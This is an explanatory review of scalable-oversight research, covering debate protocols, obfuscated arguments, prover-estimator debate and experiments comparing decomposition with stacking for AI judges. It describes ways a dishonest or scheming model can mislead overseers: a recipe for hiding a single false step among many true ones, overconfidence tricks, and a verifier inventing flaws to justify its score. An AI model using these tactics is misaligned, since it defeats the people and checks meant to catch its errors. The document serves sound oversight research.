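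For example, suppose the judge initially thinks the model is equally likely to be scheming or safe. Each paper reports a test that the model passed. If the theory behind a test is right, a safe model passes 80% of the time and a scheming model 40% of the time. If the theory is wrong, both pass 80% of the time, so the test can't distinguish them. Each theory has a 10% chance of being wrong.

After $n$ passed tests, the odds of scheming are $0.55^n$ to 1 if each paper relies on a separate theory, and $(0.9 \times 0.5^n + 0.1)$ to 1 if they all rely on the same one. The table converts these odds into probabilities.

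| Papers | Chance of scheming, separate theories | Chance of scheming, one shared theory |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 35% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 11.4% |
| 10 | 0.25% | 9.2% |
| 100 | Almost 0% | 9.1% |

With ten papers, the chance of scheming is 1 in 400 if each paper relies on a separate theory and about 1 in 11 if they all rely on the same one. Another ninety papers relying on the shared theory would hardly change the result, but a single paper testing that theory could change it a lot.

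A judge who reads the papers one at a time can't tell which column applies, because each paper alone is equally convincing in both. Factored cognition is manageable because each worker sees little of the whole, but this also hides the shared theory.

According to Bowkis and colleagues, existing protocols have no satisfactory way to deal with this. Debate, for example, breaks a claim into a deductive argument, whose parts are easy to recombine because the conclusion follows if they are all true. But the subtasks of a safety assessment return probabilities, and these alone don't determine the overall answer. If ten claims are each 90% likely, the chance that all ten are true is 35% if they are independent, 90% if they are either all true or all false, and 0% if there is always exactly one false claim.

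Correlations can arise because the agents may share weights, training data and a biased reward model, because human reviewers share biases, and because a research field shares methods and concepts. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are unknown. A group of papers can also be dependent even if no two of them appear related, as in the earlier example of three checks that looked independent in pairs.

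The connections between errors can also change from one model to the next. Suppose several papers set aside the possibility that a model could manipulate its own training. If the next model learns to do this, the papers' conclusions all fail at once, though they may have been right about every earlier model.

An agent could reduce the number of correlations to work out by picking the few most important papers, but Bowkis and colleagues point out that the judge would then have to trust the agent's choice. A judge makes the same tradeoff when relying on a critic to find the worst flaw in a report.

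### What might help

Bowkis and colleagues suggest borrowing methods from people who already combine correlated evidence, such as forecasters and safety engineers. Engineers can use a Bayesian belief network, a diagram of which claims depend on which, with probabilities attached. In the ten-paper example, the shared theory would appear once, with ten arrows leading from it, and the calculation would give 9.2% instead of 0.25%. But the diagram can only include connections that somebody has thought of, so it helps more with the arithmetic than with unknown assumptions.

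They also propose "compactification", in which an agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to contain what the research had taught. A different agent would try to predict the original papers' conclusions from the new studies alone, and the studies would be scored on how well it did. People would have far less to read and fewer correlations to track. But the studies could score perfectly by reproducing the original conclusions, including any that depend on a false theory. Catching such a theory would depend on human readers, who are more likely to notice an assumption in three studies than in three hundred.

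Another suggestion is to test whether AI agents can predict sets of correlated events, which would directly measure the skill that recombination needs. Researchers could also design new oversight protocols for correlated evidence and see whether these help non-experts on questions that experts can already answer. Completed research projects that are too recent to be in a model's training data would provide more questions with known answers. To learn which kinds of error get past which kinds of review, one team could have an agent hide errors in a collection of papers while another team, with its own AI assistance, tries to find them.

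Bowkis and colleagues also mention simpler ways to improve the judgements at the leaves, such as selecting and training the judges, or having experts revise their estimates after seeing one another's anonymous answers. They expect these methods to be insufficient, because human judgement has limits that no procedure removes. Seeing one another's answers could also make the experts' errors more alike, so anyone combining the estimates would need to keep the ones made before revision.

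## Can checking one branch replace checking the whole tree?

When a task is split into pieces, somebody normally has to check all of them. Debate is an attempt to check only a few. One model, Alice, gives an answer and breaks it into subclaims that together imply it. A second model, Bob, picks the subclaim he thinks is false. They repeat this with each subclaim Bob picks until they reach one the judge can check directly. Alice wins if that claim is true, and Bob wins if it's false. Like iterated amplification, debate needs a decomposition, but in debate an opponent chooses which part of it the judge sees.

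Suppose Alice claims that the footbridge is safe, and each claim in her argument rests on three others, for eight levels. The full tree has $3^8 = 6{,}561$ leaves. Bob chooses one claim to follow at each level, so after eight choices the judge checks only one leaf.

Irving and colleagues proposed training both models by having them play such a game against each other, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. If the bridge is safe, an honest Alice can make every subclaim true, so Bob has no false one to attack. If the bridge is unsafe, at least one of her three subclaims at every level must be false, so Bob can always win by choosing a false one.

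Bob also has to know which branch contains the error. In the debate about counting primes, he could count the primes in each half himself. In a debate where a single leaf is false and he can only judge which branch looks wrong, he reaches the false leaf 92% of the time if he picks correctly 99% of the time at each level. At 90% per level, he reaches it in 43% of debates. If he has to guess, he reaches it in one debate out of 6,561. The judge would then have to hold about 4,500 debates for an even chance of catching Alice, and it would be simpler to read all the leaves.

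### Arguments with a flaw nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates in which people played all three roles. The debaters argued about physics problems. The judges were online workers who had passed a test of attention and critical reasoning but had answered at least one easy physics question wrong.

Dishonest debaters quickly found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. For example, a debater could say something vague and decide later what it had meant. The researchers responded by adding cross-examination, an idea that Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*, trace to a conversation with Chelsea Voss. The opponent questions a copy of the debater that was saved when the statement was made, so the copy doesn't know where the debate went next. Because people can't be copied, a teammate who had seen the debate only up to that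 point answered instead. Dishonest debaters could also gain an advantage by being overconfident. If something is 98% likely and the dishonest debater says 99.99%, a judge who rewards whoever came closer to the outcome will prefer the dishonest debater 98% of the time. The researchers switched to a scoring rule that heavily penalizes overconfidence in the other 2% of cases.

They found no remedy for what they called obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is long and has a false conclusion but very few false steps, and neither debater knows where those steps are. Their simplest example is a debate over whether RSA-2048 has any factors. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes, and it is extremely hard to factor. Fast tests can show that such a number has factors without finding any.

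1. The honest debater says that it does, because a standard test reports that it does. To show that the test is reliable, the debater proves a lemma and then proves that the test is always right if the lemma is true.
2. The dishonest debater says that it doesn't. This debater picks a number $X$ and claims that no prime factor is smaller than $X$ and that none is larger, choosing $X$ so that both claims seem equally likely.
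3. The honest debater knows that at least one of those claims is false, but not which one. Anyone who could reliably tell could keep halving the range and would find a factor after about a thousand choices.
4. The dishonest debater replies in kind, saying that one of the two parts of the honest proof must be wrong but that it's hard to tell which.
5. Whichever argument they pursue, they end at a step that one debater calls correct and the other calls very probably correct.

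A step the judge checks will be correct if it comes from the honest argument, and almost certainly correct even if it comes from the dishonest one.

Barnes and Christiano didn't expect this example to cause trouble, because the honest debater could explain that checking the proof is far easier than factoring the number, so a mistake in the proof would probably have been found. They were more worried about arguments that don't differ so obviously.

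They also give a recipe for producing obfuscated arguments. To defend a false claim $F$, the debater picks a statement $A$ that is as likely to be true as false, and claims both $A$ and "if $A$, then $F$". Exactly one of these claims is false. If $A$ is true, the second claim is false. If $A$ is false, the second claim is true, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition is always true. The debater can then defend each claim with another such statement. Each round doubles the number of leaves, but still only one is false, so after ten rounds the flaw is in one leaf out of 1,024. In ordinary language, the debater would choose subclaims that an honest debater might also make, and that would be true about half the time even if the answer were wrong.

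As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, obfuscation worked for every physics question they studied, including one about an iceberg and one about a ball on a string. The flaw seemed impossible to find without looking at every step. The honest arguments were also long, and two of their trees had about 30 steps each with less than half of the argument written out. The debaters' biggest disagreement about any leaf was roughly 100% against 96%, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a leaf to side with the honest debater. Nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so the examples show that obfuscation is possible but not how often it would succeed.

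Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if checking its steps at random would reveal if it were wrong. The argument must be either small enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough to stay correct unless it has many flaws. They thought many important decisions rest on arguments that are neither. Experts often know things from long experience, and turning that knowledge into steps a layperson can check may take an enormous argument.

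Small arguments may not need debate. Both sides could write out their whole case, and a model trained to imitate a human checker could read it. In complexity theory, debaters with unlimited computing power can settle any question in PSPACE, but debaters limited to polynomial time seem to settle only those in MA, which are roughly the problems whose "yes" answers have a written proof that a fast program can check using random numbers.

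Iterated amplification has the same weakness, even though it has no dishonest debater. Suppose a person tests whether a large number is prime by dividing the possible factors into a thousand ranges and asking copies of the model whether each range contains a factor. The model can't find the factors, so it answers "no" each time. It's right about nearly every range, but the person wrongly concludes that the number is prime. In the discussion under Barnes and Christiano's post, the equivalent of an obfuscated argument is a decomposition containing questions that the model can't answer. Distinguishing it from a good decomposition can require unpacking the whole tree.

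### Writing out every step

One alternative to the tree is doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023. One model writes out every step of its reasoning, a second model points to one step, and the judge checks that step. The second model can find a false step because it can work through all of them itself. When steps need human judgement, the models predict what people would say, and people rule only on the prediction in dispute.

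For example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and says there is a 75% chance that a person would find a clear flaw in its method. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study. Alice wins if the share of raters who find a clear flaw is close enough to 75%.

The guarantees depend on three assumptions:

- The models can write out the complete argument in steps that people could check. The honest side then needs only slightly more computation than the argument itself takes.
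- The models can predict human judgements accurately.
- Small errors in those judgements don't add up too much. If no judgement's probability shifts by more than $\epsilon$, the probability of the final answer may shift by at most $K\epsilon$.

The number of human judgements then depends on $K$ and not on the length of the argument. But with the constants printed in the paper, the judge samples the disputed judgement around 20 million times even when $K$ is 1.

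The first assumption is the most restrictive. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) points out that a model may answer a question quickly using shortcuts learned in training, while a version that people could check might be as long as the training data. To avoid writing all of that out, the debaters would have to go back to exploring one branch of a tree, and obfuscated arguments would be a problem again.

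The same essay explores a way to test whether Alice is bluffing. Suppose she claims to know that a number has no factors in certain ranges. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice the same kind of question about the result. If the copy says there are no factors, Bob reveals them. If it admits that it doesn't know, Alice probably doesn't know about the original number either. This works only if Bob can invent problems that look like the real ones and whose answers he knows. He can't do this for some problems, such as certain cryptographic puzzles where inventing a solved example is as hard as solving one. In the discussion below the essay, its authors say they don't know how to make this protocol work in general but have a better one coming.

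### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

A year later, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changed Bob's role. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true. Alice, instead of Bob, then picks the subclaim to explore and says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right.

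In the last round the judge decides whether the chosen claim is true, and Alice receives

$$r = a\,(o - \hat{p})$$

where $\hat{p}$ is Bob's estimate, $o$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it's false, and $a$ is 1 if she called the estimate too low, $-1$ if too high and 0 if about right. Bob loses whatever Alice gains. Earlier rounds work the same way, except that they compare Bob's estimate for a claim with what his new estimates for its subclaims imply. The stakes rise with every round.

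If neither debater knows which one of the earlier tree's 6,561 leaves is false, Bob would almost certainly follow the wrong path and lose the original game. In the revised game, he can say that each leaf has a 1 in 6,561 chance of being false. If Alice calls his estimate too low, she gains a tiny amount almost every time and loses almost a full point once in 6,561 debates, so her average gain is zero. She also gets a separate reward at the start if Bob's opening estimate favours her answer, but Bob knows the answer is wrong, so she doesn't get that reward.

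Bob has to give odds on combinations of subclaims. If he is sure that exactly one of three subclaims is false, each is true with probability two thirds. But if he treated them as independent, his odds would imply a 30% chance that all three are true. That contradicts his view that the main claim is false, and Alice could profit from the contradiction.

The theorem has two halves, with different assumptions. The first protects the judge from a dishonest Alice, even if her argument is obfuscated. For any fixed strategy of hers, there is a Bob who keeps her average reward low and needs only moderately more computing power than she does, provided that claims are split into few subclaims. The computing power he needs includes a factor of $2^{3q}$ for $q$ subclaims, which is 512 for three subclaims and over a billion for ten. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still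 lie successfully on some of them.

The proof also shows only that a suitable Bob exists. It constructs him using a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a hard question. Training would have to find him some other way.

The second half of the theorem says when an honest Alice can win. She must be able to answer every subclaim in her decomposition correctly, and the decomposition must be stable. If each sub-answer is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, then

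$$\Pr[\text{the answer to the main claim changes}] \le \rho\,\epsilon$$

A small $\rho$ means that slight doubts about the pieces can't add up to a large doubt about the whole.

To see why she needs this, suppose the bridge really is safe and all three subclaims are true and necessary. A dishonest Bob can claim that one of them is false but that he doesn't know which. This makes him indistinguishable from an honest Bob facing an obfuscated argument, so the protocol has to treat the two alike, and Bob wins in both cases. But if any two of the three subclaims are enough to show that the bridge is safe, Bob has to claim that at least two are false. His estimates are then badly wrong, and Alice can pick one to attack.

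The first version of this theorem mistakenly defined stability using conditional probabilities, the chance that one subclaim is true given the others. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error, and the July 2026 revision uses each subclaim's own probability instead.

### Does this solve the original problem?

When Brown-Cohen and Irving announced the protocol from *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) on the AI Alignment Forum, Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments, replied that it was impressive technical work but shouldn't change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscation is a problem. She later commented that she didn't think it solved the examples in the original post.

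Her reason is that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. The difficulty was doing this without also rejecting long honest arguments, which the stability condition excludes. As she read it, the condition ruled out any argument in which errors accumulate, including a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving agreed with her first comment. The paper has kept its title, but its abstract now refers to mitigating the problem.

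Brown-Cohen and Irving say that enough independent evidence for the basic claims always allows a stable argument, but they acknowledge that nobody knows how often real questions provide it. The judge would also need some reason to think the evidence was independent. If ten safety papers rest on one theory, for example, a judge can't tell by reading them whether their evidence is independent.

Irving conceded two further limits in the same discussion. The protocol assumes Bob knows roughly what Alice knows, as he would if both were copies of one model. A much stronger Alice could hide flaws where Bob wouldn't think to look. And if the human judge is consistently biased, the debaters may end up agreeing with the bias.

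### What one path can save

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) works out exactly how much a stable argument saves. Its protocol gives the choice of branch back to Bob. Alice lists her subclaims and says which are true. Bob then calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes among them. If the sensitivity exceeds the agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and they continue from there.

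Bob doesn't need to know which subclaims are false. Suppose Alice says that two thirds of the published studies support a claim, and the majority decides. If the majority is actually against it, she must have misdescribed at least a sixth of all the studies. Bob picks at random from the two thirds, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a misdescribed study. The sensitivity, which is the same quantity as $\rho$ in prover-estimator debate, is therefore 4. But if Alice says that 50 of 99 studies support the claim, one mistake could overturn the result. Bob then has only a 1 in 50 chance of finding it, and the sensitivity is 50.

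With $d$ levels, each debate catches a false answer with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$, so the judge may need about $\rho^d$ debates to catch it. The table gives this number for eight levels, assuming every claim in the tree depends on its subclaims in the same way.

| What each claim rests on | Sensitivity | Leaves in the tree | Debates to catch a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three subclaims, any two of which are enough | 1.5 | 6,561 | 26 |
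| Three subclaims, all necessary | 3 | 6,561 | 6,561 |
| A majority of 99 studies, two thirds in favour | About 4 | 9 quadrillion | About 65,000 |
| A majority of 99 studies, 50 in favour | 50 | 9 quadrillion | 39 trillion |

If all three subclaims are necessary, the judge needs as many debates as there are leaves, so following one path saves no work. The revised definition therefore allows a long chain of necessary steps, which Barnes had understood to be forbidden, but judging the chain takes as much work as checking everything.

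Li and colleagues improved on prover-estimator debate in two other ways. Their guarantee covers every individual question, whereas the earlier one held only on average. Honesty is also each debater's best strategy whatever the other does. This should make training easier, because Bob no longer has to adapt to a particular Alice. An honest Alice still has to find a stable decomposition and answer every question in it, and everyone has to agree in advance on how the answers to subclaims combine.

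They also proved that no other protocol can do much better under the same conditions. In the tree where all three subclaims are necessary, Bob and the judge must together evaluate at least 5,249 of the 6,561 leaves to reach a verdict that is right at least 90% of the time. Bob can take over most of the judge's share by predicting the judgements himself, as in doubly-efficient debate.

This limit assumes that the leaves are separate questions, and that Bob and the judge can learn about a leaf only by asking what the human verdict on it would be. If Bob understands bridges, he might see at once that the problem lies in the wind calculation, and the limit wouldn't apply to him. Barnes hopes for a protocol that can distinguish debaters who would know which branch contained a flaw from debaters who wouldn't. Li and colleagues think progress will require assuming something about human judgement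 beyond the ability to ask for verdicts. In other areas of complexity theory, protocols became much more powerful when they could use the code of the program that gave the verdicts, but this isn't possible with a human judge, whose code nobody can read.

### Trying it with models

There is little experimental evidence on any of this. Irving said in 2025 that experiments since the original debate paper had been too weak to detect obfuscated arguments.

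Guan and Hou (2026) describe *When Debate Fails* as the first attempt to train models with prover-estimator debate from start to finish. The prover and estimator were both Llama 3.2 models with one billion parameters, which is very small. The debates were about multiple-choice questions on long passages, and two larger models stood in for the human judge. They trained the estimator after every batch of debates to make its probabilities more accurate, and the prover after every fifth batch to earn more reward.

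It didn't work, because the models exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into strategies that revealed nothing about the answer. Guan and Hou blame a mismatch between the theory and the training method. The theory describes what ideal players would do, but the training may never lead real models to play that way. They argue that the models' size isn't the whole explanation.

The theory does leave that gap open, since it proves that a good estimator exists without giving a usable way to find one. But we can't learn much from this experiment about how wide the gap is. Before training, the estimator sometimes failed to produce a valid probability, and the scoring software recorded some of those failures as perfect scores. The theorem also requires a prover that can answer every subclaim correctly, which would be hard for a model this small. And the experiment trained the estimator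 on the judge's verdict on each subclaim, whereas the protocol is designed so that the judge sees only the last one.

Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, tried replacing the contest with cooperation. Two models that disagree look for the crux, the premise or step that divides them. For up to five turns, each model reconsiders the crux and either keeps its answer or adopts the other's. A weaker model then reads the discussion and judges the answer. The process is meant to leave this judge with either a settled question or one narrow dispute.

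They tested this on 620 expert-level questions that exactly one of the two models had initially answered correctly. The table shows how often weak judges reached the right answer under each arrangement. "Separate advice" means the judge read arguments from both models, but neither model had seen the other's. The last column shows how often the better of the two models had initially been right.

| Models | Judge alone | Separate advice | Debate | Disagreement resolution | Better model's first answer |
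|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | 19.2% | 59.3% | 52.2% | 56.5% | 64.4% |
| GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | 19.9% | 54.6% | 46.3% | 67.6% | 64.9% |
| Average | 19.6% | 57.0% | 49.2% | 62.1% | 64.6% |

Disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of 12 comparisons. But with the first pair, judges did better with separate advice than with either kind of discussion. On average, always accepting Claude's first answer, or always accepting Kimi's, would have been more accurate than disagreement resolution and required no discussion.

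The judges also had little to decide. The models reached agreement on at least 96% of the questions, so only a handful of disputes reached the judge as a narrow crux. When the models agreed, the judge accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. Accuracy therefore depended almost entirely on whether the models persuaded each other of the right answer or the wrong one. Jiang and colleagues call the second outcome an "agreement trap". A stronger judge, GPT-4, did slightly better with debate, perhaps because it could learn from the conflict.

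Jiang and colleagues assume that both models are honestly trying to find the answer, and say that a dishonest model would threaten both debate and disagreement resolution. But debate rewards one model for objecting. In disagreement resolution, if one model gives in to a falsehood that the other states confidently, the discussion ends and the judge will almost certainly accept the result.

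## Which structure does better on which kinds of task?

Most oversight experiments compare one structure with an unaided judge. Very few run stacking and decomposition on the same task with the same resources, so most evidence about which structure suits which task is indirect. In *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025) wrote that researchers had no systematic way to compare oversight protocols, and that the usual experiments on debate didn't generalize to other protocols. They proposed scoring every protocol by how much it favors a model telling the truth over deceiving, but demonstrated this only on debate.

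Both structures use more labour than a single judgement, and the extra labour might explain any improvement. For example, critique of critique lost most of its advantage when Wen and colleagues compared it with a majority vote that took equal effort.

### Grading against a long checklist

Akinwande, Kolter and Nayebi (2026) come closest to a direct comparison in *Sharding Prevents LLM Oversight Failures and Adversarial Exploitation*. They had Claude models grade work against lists of criteria that experts had already applied to it. They either had one judge assess all the criteria at once or split the criteria among several judges, which they call sharding. To separate the effect of splitting the work from that of a larger budget, they also tested a single judge with the same budget as the whole group.

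The table shows agreement with the experts on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect (Cohen's kappa).

| Work graded | Judge | One judge | One judge, team's budget | Criteria divided among judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attempt to replicate a research paper, 116 criteria | Opus 4.8 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.79 |
| Legal documents | Opus 4.8 | 0.61 | 0.63 | 0.66 |
| Reports of clinical trials, 22 questions each | Haiku 4.5 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.42 |

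The larger budget barely helped the single judge. In a separate audit, overloaded judges reported leaving about three quarters or more of the criteria unchecked. Dividing the criteria could also make up for a weaker model. On the replication task, a team of Sonnet 4.6 judges agreed with the experts more than a single Opus 4.6 judge did (0.75 against 0.68), and matched the Opus judge when it had the team's budget.

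Every judge in a team read the whole submission but assessed only some of the criteria. This avoids the main weakness of the hundred page-readers in the footbridge example, none of whom could see both page 12 and page 80. But splitting the criteria very finely uses many more input tokens, because every extra judge has to read everything again. Giving each judge 32 criteria produced an agreement of 0.86, compared with 0.73 for one criterion per judge, and used about one twenty-third as many input tokens.

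Splitting the task didn't help when a single judge could handle all of it. Stronger models did as well on the 22 clinical questions when they took them all at once. A single judge could also check 64 unrelated code patches at once without getting worse, because each patch needed only a direct reading. For moderately long lists, a remedy that used fewer resources than splitting also worked. On the legal documents, a single judge did as well as a team when it had to fill in a table with a supporting quotation for every criterion. With 116 criteria, however, the single judge was 0.17 behind the team even with the table.

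Akinwande and colleagues then added stacking to the split. Within each group, models argued opposite sides of each criterion, and another step settled their disagreements. Across four research submissions, splitting alone had raised agreement by 0.098 over the single judge with the same budget as the team. The extra layers raised the gain to 0.147, but they used roughly twice the resources on each disputed criterion, so the budgets in this part of the comparison aren't equal. Cross-examination added nothing further, and on the legal documents no extra layer improved on plain splitting. Having models argue opposite sides helped more when an adversary had written a persuasive case for every criterion, and splitting alone did little to counter those cases.

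On this evidence, decomposition contributed about twice as much as stacking. But experts had already written the criteria, and writing them is the hard part of decomposition.

### Code

Critics have helped with code in some tests but not in others. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese et al., 2024) found that model-written critiques helped people find bugs in model-written programs, although the critics sometimes made up problems. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested three pairs of models on competitive programming problems and found that a critic helped the judge in one pair and made no difference in the other two.

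The best evidence for splitting concerns SQL, the standard language for querying databases. A query can run without errors and return plausible results, yet answer a different question from the one the user asked. *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation* (Zhang, Roy and Yang, 2026) describes a program that divides a long query into smaller ones that together compute exactly the same result, including any mistakes. A language model writes a requirement for each piece without seeing its code. The judge then checks each piece against its requirement, assuming that the pieces feeding into it are correct, and rejects the query if any piece fails.

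One of their examples is a query about small orders, meaning those below 20% of the average quantity for the same part. Suppose the query doesn't match the parts, so it uses the average over all parts. In the full query, the threshold still looks sensible. In the split version, the mistake is easy to see because the piece that should calculate the threshold for a given part doesn't take a part as input.

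Twenty students who knew SQL each checked one whole query and one split query. They rejected 10 of 11 wrong queries in the split form and 4 of 11 in the whole form, and they accepted all the correct queries in both. They also located the error in nine of the ten split-form rejections. The split form was slightly faster on correct queries, but on wrong ones the median student spent 931 seconds on it and 486 on the whole form. Students who spotted an error in a whole query could stop there, but most missed it, so some probably approved the query too soon.

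The researchers controlled the number of judgements more carefully when the judges were AIs. The table shows how GPT-5.6 Sol did on 243 wrong queries and 62 correct ones.

| Method | Wrong queries rejected | Correct queries rejected |
|---|---|---|
| One judgement of the whole query | 61 | 6 |
| Repeated judgements of the whole query, as many as there are pieces | 83 | 6 |
| One judgement of each piece | 97 | 8 |

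More than half of the improvement came from looking more often, and the rest from splitting. The judge still missed most of the wrong queries.

The judge also caught 13 errors when checking whole queries that it missed when checking the pieces. In one case, an early step kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later step turned each of them into an extra row in the result. Each step met its own requirement, so the error showed only in the whole query. The simplest remedy is to use both methods and reject a query if either the whole or any piece fails. This raised the number of errors caught to 110, with only one or two more false alarms.

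Splitting queries into smaller pieces made judges stricter. With about eight pieces per query instead of one, three AI judges rejected 27 to 35 percentage points more of the wrong queries, but also 29 to 35 points more of the correct ones. For GPT-5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, average accuracy (the mean of the success rates on wrong and correct queries) changed by less than 3 points however finely the researchers split the queries. For these two judges, splitting mostly replaced missed errors with false alarms. GPT-5.6 Sol's average accuracy rose by almost 6 points at the best piece size.

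### Mathematics

In mathematics, researchers usually frame the choice as process supervision, which gives feedback on every step of a solution, versus outcome supervision, which gives feedback only on the result. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman et al., 2023) found that process supervision produced more reliable checkers of maths solutions than outcome supervision did. Mathematics suits this kind of splitting because a written solution is already divided into steps, and a reader can often tell whether each step follows from those before it.

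Newer work makes the two kinds of supervision look less like alternatives. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model reads a solution, reasons about it, labels every step right or wrong and then gives an overall verdict. Only the verdict affects its reward, but its step labels improved too, presumably because finding the bad step helps it reach the right verdict. This seems to conflict with *DeepSeekMath-V2*, in which Shao and colleagues closed a loophole that let a verifier rewarded only for its score invent flaws to justify that score. Both can be true if training on verdicts improves the labels on average without making every stated reason sound.

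Whole proofs give a closer comparison of the two structures. Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, had a model rewrite each proof as self-contained modules, each with its own premises, conclusion and argument in ordinary language. The model then checked each module separately, assuming that the modules it relied on were correct. A final step separated serious complaints from minor ones, such as those about typos. One proof included a lemma that a set can't contain both a number and its negative. A later module treated the lemma as meaning that all the nonzero numbers in the set have the same sign, and the checker caught the mismatch.

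The baseline was the same model, GPT-5.4 mini, looking for errors in the original proof. On 200 competition proofs, both methods found around 90% of the wrong steps. On 100 research papers with errors that the authors had later corrected, splitting found clearly more of the errors. It also raised fewer false alarms on both sets. The advantage therefore appeared where the proofs were longest, as it did with the longest checklists. Both methods ran eight times per proof, but each run of the split version did more work because it also had to rewrite the proof and check every module. The rewriting can introduce new mistakes or fix the author's without reporting them, so the system compares the two versions and patches any discrepancies.

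A proof is valid if every module is valid and the premises match, so recombination is simple. Grading a flawed proof is harder because a mistake in a fundamental step can cost marks throughout the solution. Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, handled this with something closer to stacking. For each grade from 0 to 7, a model writes a case for giving the proof that grade. The same model then acts as a judge and rates the cases repeatedly, concentrating on the most promising ones. On a set of 48 solutions with planted errors, this matched experts' grades more closely than a majority vote of 16 separate attempts. (Experts don't fully agree either. Two of them gave exactly the same grade 58% of the time, though 85% of their grades were within one point.)

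### Fact-checking

Splitting a statement into separate claims looks like an obvious way to check facts. A checker could look up each of the three claims in "The bridge opened in 2004, uses grade 355 steel and has never closed for repairs." *CREDENCE* (2026) suggests this might help because strong support for two of the claims can hide evidence against the third. An error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) found the same problem when the splitting was too coarse. The checker tended to accept statements that still had several parts on partial evidence.

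The measured benefits are less consistent. In *MiniCheck* (2024), splitting claims barely changed GPT-4's accuracy but multiplied the cost by two to four. *Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu et al., 2024) traces such conflicting results to several factors, including how researchers define the pieces and which evidence they attach to each.

Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, directly tested matching evidence to subclaims. They collected rumours that had spread on Twitter during breaking news and split them into subclaims. People then marked which sentences in news articles were relevant to each subclaim and whether the subclaim was true. The table shows how well Qwen3-14B judged the original rumours, measured by macro-F1, a score from 0 to 100 that gives true and false rumours equal weight.

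| What the model received | Score |
|---|---|
| The whole claim with all the evidence | 56.4 |
| Subclaims with all the evidence repeated for each, plus people's verdicts on them | 58.7 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence for each, plus people's verdicts on them | 62.7 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence, no verdicts | 54.9 |
| Subclaims with matching evidence, plus a model's verdicts on them | 59.6 |
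| Subclaims with all the evidence repeated, plus a model's verdicts on them | 43.4 |

The gain of about six points is an upper bound, because it depends on people matching evidence to each subclaim and judging every subclaim correctly. When a model gave the verdicts instead, about half of the gain remained if the evidence matched, but splitting made the results much worse if it didn't. On a larger set of claims from many subjects, with neither matched evidence nor human verdicts, splitting lowered the score from 75.5 to 68.8.

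Confidently wrong verdicts on subclaims also did more harm than answers of "unverified". A weaker checker that often answered "unverified" led to nearly as good a final score as Qwen3-14B did, even though it labelled subclaims less accurately.

Splitting can also direct attention to side issues. *Think Right, Not More* (2025) found that it reduced accuracy on numerical claims because the model's reasoning drifted towards subquestions that were not central to the claim. Trying the whole claim many times already covered its different aspects, so splitting added little.

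There is less evidence on stacking for fact-checking, but some of it is encouraging. In *Debating Truth* (2025), debate between models beat a single checker, a majority vote and a cooperative discussion. Extra computation probably doesn't fully explain debate's advantage over a single checker, because the vote also used extra computation and improved on a single GPT-4o checker by only 0.6 points.

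### When the judge lacks the text or the skill

Early debate experiments often tested judges who couldn't see the source. Khan and colleagues (2024), for example, had debaters argue about a passage that the judge couldn't read. Debate beat consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer, partly because a second debater could supply evidence that the first left out. The advantage shrank when the judge could read the passage.

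*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton et al., 2024) extended the comparison to tasks such as mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge was less skilled than the debaters but could see the whole problem. Debate's gains over consultancy were smaller on these tasks. Some comparisons had also understated consultancy's performance, because they forced the consultant to defend an answer it wouldn't have chosen.

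Elasky and colleagues (2026) removed that handicap. A stronger model argued for its own solution to a programming problem or a visual logic puzzle, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. In the debate condition, a critic also said whether it agreed with the solution. The table shows how much the critic improved the judge's score over consultancy, measured as in the fact-checking table. It also shows, based on reviews of the transcripts, how often judges who reached a correct verdict had done their own checking.

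| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from the critic (points) | Judge checked, no critic | Judge checked, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 7.3 or 14.0, depending on the prompt | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
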